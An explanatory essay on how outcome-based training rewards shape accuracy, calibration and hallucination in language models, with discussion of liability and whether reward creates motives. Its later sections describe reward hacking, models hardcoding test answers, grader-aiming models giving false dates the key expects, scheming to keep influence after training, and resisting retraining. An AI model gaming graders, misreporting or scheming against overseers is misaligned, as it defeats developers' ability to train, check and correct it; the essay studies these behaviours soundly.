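# How outcome feedback shapes accuracy incentives in trained AI systems

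## How feedback trains a model, and what accuracy means

Outcome feedback is a training signal based on how an AI system's answer turned out: whether it matched an answer key, whether a reader approved of it, or whether events proved it right. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on it heavily. A program, a person or another model assigns each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A reward scheme has a strong accuracy incentive if it gives higher rewards to true answers and honest confidence than to the alternatives, and a weak one if a bluff or a pleasing falsehood gets just as high a reward.

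### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit an enormous body of existing text. Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage, and it is not yet a good assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

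Those later stages are called post-training. Developers usually begin by showing the model example questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. They then give it feedback, which takes two main forms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. Most reward models use a formula in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the template for later systems after 2022, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage.

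Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. This method produced the "reasoning" models of late 2024 and 2025, which write out their working at length before they answer.

### One update, step by step

A model asked for the birth date of a minor engraver can give different answers on different tries, because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses this variation. With ten answers to the question, one update works as follows.

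1. The model produces ten answers.
2. The grader scores them. Three have the right date and earn 1; seven have a wrong date and earn 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, 0.3, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46. Each right answer comes out at +1.53 and each wrong answer at −0.65. Researchers call this adjusted score the advantage.
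4. The weights shift. Every token in a right answer becomes slightly more likely in that place, in proportion to 1.53, and every token in a wrong answer slightly less likely, in proportion to 0.65.

Two mechanisms keep the step small. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained by this method alone, using 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

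The advantages in a group always sum to zero because the algorithm measures each answer only against the others. If all ten answers are right, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers select training questions beforehand, keeping those that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time.

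A rare success gets a large advantage. If one answer in ten is right, its advantage is +3.0 and each of the other nine gets −0.33. A variant of the method skips the division by the standard deviation, which would change these values to +0.9 and −0.1. Its proponents object that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers got the same result. Lambert points out, however, that a hard question with a single success may be exactly the one worth learning from.

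The arithmetic doesn't include whether an answer is true, either, so truth affects training only through the grader's scores. If the scores come from a reward model and all ten answers are false, the most persuasive one still has a positive advantage, and training makes answers like it more common.

### Where the grade comes from

The simplest grader is an answer key. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up the primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final number from its response and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, the grader is a test suite, which runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs the developers already have.

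Human raters can judge things that no answer key covers, such as whether an explanation is clear. But they are slow and expensive, so in RLHF the reward model replaces them for most of the training. Sometimes another model also makes the comparisons that the reward model learns from. The helpfulness grader in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time. For mathematics, code and logic, the project used fixed rules because DeepSeek had found learned graders prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in a way the designers did not intend.

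A grade can also come from a later event. If a model predicts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the forecast is graded on whether it rains, so no one has to know the answer when the model makes the forecast.

All of these are outcome feedback as long as the grade depends on the finished answer. DeepSeek deliberately trained the first model in its R1 project this way, rewarding it for a correct final answer and a required format, with no constraint on its reasoning. A right answer reached by a blunder therefore earned the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

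Process feedback also grades the steps in an answer. *DeepSeekMath* describes both versions of the update. Under outcome feedback, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, based on the answer as a whole. Under process feedback, a reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps, so a sound opening and a botched ending can get different advantages. This requires a person or a model to judge the steps. A question of simple recall may have hardly any steps to judge, which is one reason to use birth dates as a test case for outcome feedback.

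### Accuracy, abstention and calibration

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The error rate is the share it answers incorrectly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". The three add up to 100%, so two models with the same accuracy can have different error rates if one abstains more often.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, but it can also matter a lot whether the model answers the rest wrongly or leaves them unanswered. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right, got 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. The accuracy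 of o4-mini was higher, but when GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right about 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini, and it made just over a quarter as many errors on the whole test. Most of those errors are what researchers call hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact.

A model can also answer everything and attach a confidence, q, to each answer. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

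Two measures are standard. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, averaged over all answers. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability.

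Consider three imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions and get 30 right each.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B | 30% on every question | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on 20 questions, 15% on 80 | 18 of 20, and 12 of 80 | 0 | 0.12 |

The three models are equally accurate. A user who trusts model A will act on 70 errors. A user of model B knows to expect errors but cannot tell which answers are right. With model C, the user can accept the 20 confident answers, two of which are wrong, and look up the other 80 elsewhere. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score distinguishes B from C, because it also rewards a model for separating its likely successes from its likely failures.

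Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one small model in two ways on questions that require combining several facts. One version reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, and the other reached 62.1% with a calibration error of 0.03.

A well-calibrated source is not necessarily truthful. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the highest possible calibration error if they are all right.

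Reliability is a broader concept than calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm from failures. Calibration is part of predictability. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose each succeeds in half of all runs, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. On the paper's measure of consistency, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. The paper applied its measures to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

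*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. For a system that answers questions, the most important property is calibration, which the paper phrases as "When the system is confident, is it correct".

### A batch of birth dates

Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of many obscure people, and its best guess is right three times in ten. Birthdays make a good example because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling or grammar from regularities in text, but there is no rule for working out a person's birthday from their name. Random guessing would be right about once in 365 tries. The model does more than a hundred times better, so it has evidently learned something about these birthdays from its training text, but not enough to answer reliably.

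The chance that an answer is correct is p, here 0.3. A birth date is already fixed, and Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1; the uncertainty lies with a predictor that has limited information. So p is the share of answers the model gets right among questions on which it is equally sure. A model that states a confidence of q = 0.3 on all of these questions is calibrated, and one that states q = 0.9 is badly overconfident.

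The value of p therefore depends on both the model and the question. Models B and C in the table answered the same 100 questions, but these form a single group with p = 0.3 for B and two groups, one with p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.15, for C.

p also differs from the share of right answers in the worked update, which was three in ten too but came from ten answers to one question. If the model gives the same date every time it is asked about a given person, it could be right on all ten tries for 30 questions out of 100 and wrong on all ten for the other 70, and p would still be 0.3. With right-or-wrong grades, though, all ten answers to each question would get the same grade, so the group-relative update would leave the weights unchanged.

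A genealogist who sells clients wrong birth dates risks losing fees and reputation, and so has reason to check the parish register or admit that the record is missing. A language model has no fees or reputation to lose. When it gives a wrong date in training, an algorithm changes its weights to make similar answers less likely, and these changes usually stop after training. Can grading a model's answers encourage accuracy the way the risk of personal loss does for people who supply facts for a living?

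## The argument that a source must pay for its errors to be reliable

One answer is that it cannot, because a source with nothing to lose has no reason to get things right. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A source is reliable only if being accurate pays off for that source.
2. Being accurate pays off only for a source that bears the cost of its own errors.
3. AI systems bear no cost when they make errors.
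4. So AI systems are not reliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks an AI system can be reliable has to reject at least one of them.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the general idea in *Skin in the Game* (2018), a book mainly about people. He distrusts anyone who keeps the gains from a judgement while others bear the losses. One of his examples is the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, and the penalty gives him a reason to act on that knowledge. Taleb also thinks such penalties can improve a trade even if its members learn nothing from them, because the penalties remove bad practitioners.

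*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to language models. A person who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it. Listeners keep track of how reliable each speaker has been, often separately for each subject, and discount people who have been wrong before. They can also cross-examine a speaker, or trace a rumour back and find that two apparently independent witnesses heard it from the same third person. TsviBT argues that none of this works on text from a language model, because the text has no thinker behind it on whom anyone could enforce a norm.

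Most of that concerns what readers can do with a claim, and it could hold even if the model were nearly always right. But one of TsviBT's observations is about accuracy. People asked about a specialised topic, such as crop rotation, will generally admit that they don't know, unless they have some special reason to look knowledgeable. Language models do this much less. When TsviBT tried them on reproductive biology, they routinely gave misleading or out-of-date summaries. Under the stakes argument, models bluff more because bluffing can have bad consequences for a person but has none for the model.

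This explanation has two problems. First, people who want to look knowledgeable have a stake in their reputation, and that stake pushes them towards bluffing. Second, the two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison had equally little at stake, yet GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini, so something other than a stake must have produced the difference.

### Reliable instruments with nothing to lose

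A mercury thermometer is reliable because mercury expands with heat, even though the thermometer gains nothing from a correct reading. A weather model computes tomorrow's rain from today's measurements and the physics of the atmosphere. The forecasters who run it may care a great deal about being right, but the program itself has nothing to lose if it is wrong. If premise 1 covers every kind of source, these two examples refute it.

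Psychologists have also compared formulas with professionals who had reputations to protect. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes two examples. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical models with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The models used only some of the information that the judges had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the scores the same way every time, whereas people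 who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

A defender of the argument could narrow premise 1 to sources that are able to bluff. Physics fixes the thermometer's reading, whereas a language model can produce any date, and only its training could tie that date to the one in the parish register. This restriction seems fair. The thermometer example is no evidence that language models are reliable, but it shows that a source needs no stake of its own if something else connects its output to the facts. The defender therefore has to explain why training could never make that connection.

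The defender could also point out that the thermometer's manufacturer would lose customers by selling bad thermometers. But the defender would then be conceding that someone other than the source can bear the loss.

### People with a great deal to lose

According to the argument, stakes are necessary for reliability but may not be sufficient. Much of its appeal, though, comes from the idea that stakes make people accurate, and the evidence suggests that they improve accuracy less than most of us assume.

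Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in human judgement, and Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that go with the outcome, and enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, because there were early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A stock trader has little to learn from, however much money is at risk, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict how the stock will do.

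A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, sorted professions by whether their experienced members showed real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors did, while stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Stakes don't seem to explain this division. Test pilots and grain inspectors both performed well, though a test pilot's mistake can be fatal and a grain inspector's usually isn't. Stockbrokers performed poorly despite having plenty to lose.

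Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at only some parts of their work. Auditors may judge hard data such as accounts receivable well but be much worse at judging signs of fraud. This is perhaps the most telling evidence in the review, since the same person's reliability differs between tasks even though the same career is at stake.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them, and each new case seemed to confirm his judgment. People can also ignore sound feedback. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he continued to feel sure about each new candidate even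 though statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Larrick and Feiler likewise conclude in their review chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task.

Unlike these comparisons, *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) varied the stakes directly, in an experiment with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee. The researchers then announced a bonus for a correct answer to a new pair of questions of a different type. They randomly assigned each session to a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

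The questions came from four classic demonstrations of biased thinking:

- **The Cognitive Reflection Test** uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.
- **Base-rate problems** test whether people take account of how rare something is. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, a woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most people guess far too high.
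- **The Wason task** shows four cards and a rule, such as "every card with an even number on one side is green on the other". Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule.
- **Anchoring questions** ask for an estimate just after the student has seen an irrelevant number.

The researchers used an abstract version and a more intuitive version of the base-rate and Wason problems. The table compares the two bonus sizes on every task except anchoring.

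| Task | Extra time with large bonus | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, as head counts | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Wason, coloured cards | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Wason, legal drinking age | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points |

The large bonus clearly made the students try harder, but only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On the anchoring questions they took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as strongly as before. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and economics students to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% with the large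 one.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people override a hasty first answer but rarely helps them find the right approach to a harder problem. Across the tasks, an additional minute of thought was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The students also didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing. Their confidence averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for the Wason tasks, including the abstract version that only 14% of them solved. Their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

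However, the experiment could not rule out gains of up to 18 points on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on the head-count version of the base-rate problems. More importantly, the students had to answer on the spot, with no feedback between questions and no reward for admitting ignorance. A genealogist, by contrast, can check the parish register. Stakes may matter much more when people can check, train, ask for help or decline to answer.

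For the batch of birth dates, this suggests that a larger stake would not help a source remember a date it never learned. If its best guess is right three times in ten, even a severe penalty for errors won't make that guess right more often. The penalty could change whether the source guesses at all and how confident it says it is.

### What counts as a cost

The Nairobi students could not lose money by answering wrongly, only miss a bonus, yet they clearly gained by being accurate. For premise 2 to be true, then, a missed gain has to count as a cost. But that makes premise 3 implausible, because a model that gives a wrong answer in training also misses a reward that a right answer would have earned. If only an actual loss counts as a cost, premise 3 becomes plausible again, but premise 2 is false. The argument seems to work because it uses "cost" in one sense in premise 2 and another in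 premise 3.

People who say that AI systems have nothing at stake may mean any of four kinds of consequence. The first is a loss, where an error leaves the source itself worse off. The second is a sanction, where other people hold the error against the source, for example by trusting it less. The third is legal liability, where a court orders someone to pay for the harm. The fourth is a penalty that changes what the source does next time, whether or not anyone suffers.

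In *AI assertion*, the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn (2025) ask whether an AI system can assert anything, as a person does when telling you the date of a wedding. They require that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first requirement, because its outputs are only meant to be likely continuations of a text. Later training for correctness, or for staying faithful to source documents, may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still cannot be sanctioned.

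Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break the sanction requirement into three conditions:

1. People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. RLHF may also satisfy the sensitivity condition, since people's judgements of an answer's credibility shape how the model responds in future. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a present-day chatbot. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for the loss to be bad for it.

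They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism in a way, but it would be odd to say that anyone had sanctioned it or that it had asserted that the room was at 21 degrees. On this view, fine-tuning a language model for correctness is a more elaborate version of the button, because it changes the model's outputs without making errors bad for the model.

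This argument has some force when applied to assertion, but the example supports the opposite conclusion about reliability, because a thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints should be more accurate than one that doesn't. Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion concerns the kind of act a chatbot performs when it gives you a date, and a chatbot could fail their test while getting every date right.

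Williams and Bayne reply that the capacity to assert comes in degrees, and that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhat like toddlers. They don't think the thermometer deserves the same status, since it can't explain or defend its readings and has no grasp of what they mean. When a carer tells a young child that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur, the child can learn from the correction, even though losing credibility isn't bad for the child in any robust sense. This matters for the stakes argument because the child is a human source whose accuracy improves through correction with no reputation at stake.

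The four kinds of cost come apart in familiar cases.

| Case | Loss to the source | Sanction | Legal liability | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogist who loses clients over wrong dates and starts checking registers | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Trader who loses his savings and keeps trading on hunches | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fully insured firm that owes damages and goes on selling the same product | Little | Perhaps | Yes | No |
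| Thermometer with a feedback button | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language model in training | No, if Butlin and Viebahn are right | No, if they are right | No | Yes |

A source's next answer becomes more accurate only if its behaviour changes in the right direction. Losses, sanctions and liability matter to accuracy to the extent that they cause such a change or remove the source altogether, as Taleb says they do with bad practitioners.

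Still, a human stake has an advantage that the table leaves out. The genealogist's fear of losing clients applies to every new request, including those involving kinds of record she has never seen, because she can work out that a mistake there would also hurt her business. A penalty in training acts on graded questions, and whether the resulting change extends to other questions is an empirical matter. I think this is the strongest remaining part of the stakes argument, but it is a much weaker claim than premise 1.

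### When the developer or the user pays

When a chatbot gets something wrong, someone usually suffers for it. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, a mistake that can damage a lawyer's professional standing. A developer can lose customers or face a lawsuit. So perhaps an AI system can be reliable because the people behind it have something to lose, as a thermometer can be because its manufacturer does.

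It isn't always clear who those people are. If a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, the department takes responsibility for what the system writes. Williams and Bayne point out that in an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, no one obviously fills the department's role. Courts face a similar difficulty. According to the law article *How to Count AIs*, governing AI agents requires tying each of their actions to a human principal, which is hard when the systems can copy, split and merge.

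The law on AI errors is also unsettled. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, report that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive now covers software and AI systems. It imposes strict liability, so injured people need not prove the producer was at fault. But the EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault for a broad range of damage. In the United States, it is unclear whether the law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content also protects a company whose model makes up a falsehood. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, propose a framework for cases where such a falsehood defames someone.

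Lawsuits work best when one error does visible harm to one person. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or missing perspectives. Each answer may be too minor to sue over, but together they could degrade what a society knows. The researchers searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The most promising precedent was a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

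They therefore propose giving language model providers a new legal duty to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, and draw on diverse and representative sources. This duty would cover harms that individual lawsuits miss, but someone would have to decide what counts as careless on disputed questions, which is much harder than checking a birth date.

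De Chiara and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out who should pay for errors if the law makes someone pay. In their model, an expert such as a surgeon chooses between a safe course and a risky one that brings a gain but may harm a third party. An AI system gives the expert advice, which is correct if the system is working from sound information and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert can't observe how much it spends. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations.

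Some invented numbers show how liability affects the decision to check. Suppose the risky operation earns the surgeon $10,000 and has a 30% chance of going wrong, which would cause $50,000 of harm. The AI system has sound information 60% of the time, so its advice is right in 80% of cases.

- Without advice, the expected harm is $15,000. A surgeon who is liable for it chooses the safe course.
- If the system recommends the operation, the chance of harm falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 9.7%. The expected harm is now about $4,800, and the liable surgeon operates.
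- There is still a 32% chance that the recommendation was a coin toss. A perfect check would reveal this and save the surgeon from a bad bet, so it is worth about $1,600.
- If the developer is liable instead, and the surgeon cares about nothing but money, the check is worth nothing. It could only talk the surgeon out of a $10,000 fee.

Making the user liable gives the user the right incentives to check, but leaves the developer with no reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable does the reverse. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is the better rule only when checking is critical and liability actually leads users to check. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves. They also consider making users liable only if they failed to check, but a court would then need to establish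 whether the user had checked.

Some of their results are less intuitive. Developer liability can make experts use AI less, because an expert who expects to skip the checks may fear for his reputation. Better technology can make things worse by discouraging checks that are still worthwhile. And if people get better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in preventing them. These results assume idealised agents who calculate correctly, which real people often don't, as the Nairobi students illustrate. But they show that a larger penalty or a better checker doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate.

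Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, found that the pay needed to keep human checkers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. This is partly because checkers have fewer errors to catch. If each check takes a dollar's worth of effort and the only reward is a bonus for each error caught, the bonus must be at least $10 when one output in ten is wrong, and $1,000 when one in a thousand is. Some organisations may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps its checkers alert.

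All of these costs fall on people and firms. They affect a language model's output only if somebody responds by changing the model or the system around it. A firm can instead buy insurance, raise its prices or add a disclaimer. Wachter and colleagues collected several disclaimers, including a notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Such a notice may make users more careful, but it doesn't change the model's answers.

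If a court ordered a developer to pay $10 for every wrong birth date its model gave, 70 errors in a batch of 100 questions would cost the developer $700. If the developer only paid, the model would be wrong just as often on the next batch. The penalty would improve the answers only if the developer changed the system. For example, it could retrain the model with points deducted for wrong dates, release a version that guesses less, or connect the model to a database of parish records without changing the model itself. A developer who made the same changes out of curiosity, without a lawsuit, would end up with the same system.

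## Whether a reward gives a trained model an incentive

A genealogist who checks the parish register because she is afraid a mistake would lose her clients has an incentive in the ordinary sense, which is a motive. Her knowledge of the consequences affects what she does. When machine learning researchers say that a reward scheme gives a model an incentive to be accurate, they may mean something much weaker, namely that training under the scheme exerts a selection pressure that makes accurate answers more common.

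The update on ten answers about the engraver's birthday involved only selection pressure. The right dates got an advantage of +1.53, but that number never appeared in any text the model read. The procedure doesn't require a model to have information about graders or to act on it. Some models may still come to act on such information, which would affect their behavior when the grader is wrong or missing.

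### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce systems whose main goal is reward. For example, if a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, the button press is the reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes us think of something pleasant that anyone would want.

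1. While the robot tidies up, the computations that drive it are about trash: recognising it, reaching for it, finding the can.
2. Pressing the button strengthens the computations that led to the press, so it strengthens these.
3. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the training doesn't create a desire for the button.
4. A more capable robot might later work out what the button does. It could then foresee that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. If its goal is to put trash away, it has a reason not to press.

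People often restate the point by saying that reward selects behaviour and is never handed to the model. A breeder who keeps only the fastest pigeons ends up with fast pigeons, though no pigeon flew fast in order to be chosen. The breeder also ends up with whatever traits happened to accompany speed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training, rather than to look for the coin.

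Training favours models that score well, but Turner argues that this doesn't show it will produce a model that wants to score well. By the same reasoning, most people would make passing on their genes their aim in life, because evolution selected our ancestors for doing so, yet few people do. Also, if a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

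Theorems also show that some learning algorithms end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems assume a learner that explores far more than any real one could. If the theorems applied to people, people would be compelled to cross the world for cocaine because it would be so rewarding. But people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

Language models pose a more serious problem for the argument. The tidying robot has no concept of reward when its training begins, but pretraining text contains many references to exams, graders and reinforcement learning, so a language model can start post-training already able to write "the grader probably checks the format". If writing this leads to higher scores, training will make it more common. The 2022 essay did not analyse this case. Turner has since accepted that it undermines one of the original arguments,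 and now considers reward-driven models more likely than before, but still does not think ordinary training will produce them by itself.

Turner argues that reward hacking doesn't show that a model values the score for its own sake, because a model that games a test has found an unintended way to meet the specification. This was a reply to the many readers who thought that frequent reward hacking had already refuted Turner's view. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

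Meinke (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026) also distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, but is much more worried about reward-seeking. Either can occur without the other.

| | Model reasons about what would score well | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour** | Hardcodes the answers to a test after concluding that this will earn more | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |
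| **Intended behaviour** | Solves the task properly because a grader would probably catch a shortcut | Solves the task properly without considering the grader |

Meinke thinks that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. Some of the disagreement with Turner is about definitions. Turner's "reward optimizer" would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. ("Belief" here is shorthand for information in the model that affects its outputs.) Their condition is much easier to meet and more relevant to accuracy, because a model can give a false date that it expects the answer key to contain without tampering with its reward function.

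### Which motives training can select for

*Physics of RL*, a post that builds a mathematical model of the process, starts from the simplest account of how motives arise, the behavioral selection model. *Physics of RL* puts it roughly like this: a pattern of reasoning that goes along with high reward becomes more common during reinforcement learning. To see which patterns those are, proponents draw a causal graph of how a pattern comes to be selected. For the birth-date questions, the graph is a chain:

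true date given → answer matches the key → reward → more influence for whatever produced the answer → effects of the trained model on the world

There is also a side branch, because an answer can match the key without being true if the key contains a mistake.

A model can aim at any point in this graph. One that aims at the true date will earn full marks as long as the key is right, while one that aims at reward will earn them even when the key is wrong, provided it can work out the key's answer. A model might also aim at something at the far end of the graph, such as promoting a cause after its release, and answer well in training only to keep its influence until then. Researchers call this scheming. Finally, a model may have no overall aim, just a large collection of habits that together cover the training questions.

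Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of models, including reward-seekers, that aim at being selected or at something that leads closely to it. Another member of this family would try to keep its influence after training, even if that lowered its current score. Developers could in principle distinguish the two by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, while a model that wanted lasting influence would refuse, because accepting would give the developers a reason to retrain it. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour, such as training on the test set or downplaying problems, as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

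High reward isn't enough to make a motive likely, because training starts from what the pretrained model already tends to do. If a model never tries a trick, training can't reinforce it, however much reward it would have earned. This resembles Bayesian inference, which combines new evidence with how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Developers also test models before release and may retrain or reject those that do badly, which adds a second round of selection with different criteria.

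### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models know the same amount about obscure people and get the same 30 birth dates right out of 100. One aims at the truth and another at the grader's approval. The third has a set of habits, such as preferring a date that appears near the word "born". All three give the same answers in training, so they get the same rewards, and checking those answers against the key can't tell them apart.

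Suppose that whoever compiled a new part of the key mistakenly copied baptism dates instead of birth dates. The models know both dates for ten of these people, and the questions contain enough clues to reveal the mistake. The truth-aiming model earns nothing for its ten true answers, while the grader-aiming model earns ten points for its ten false ones.

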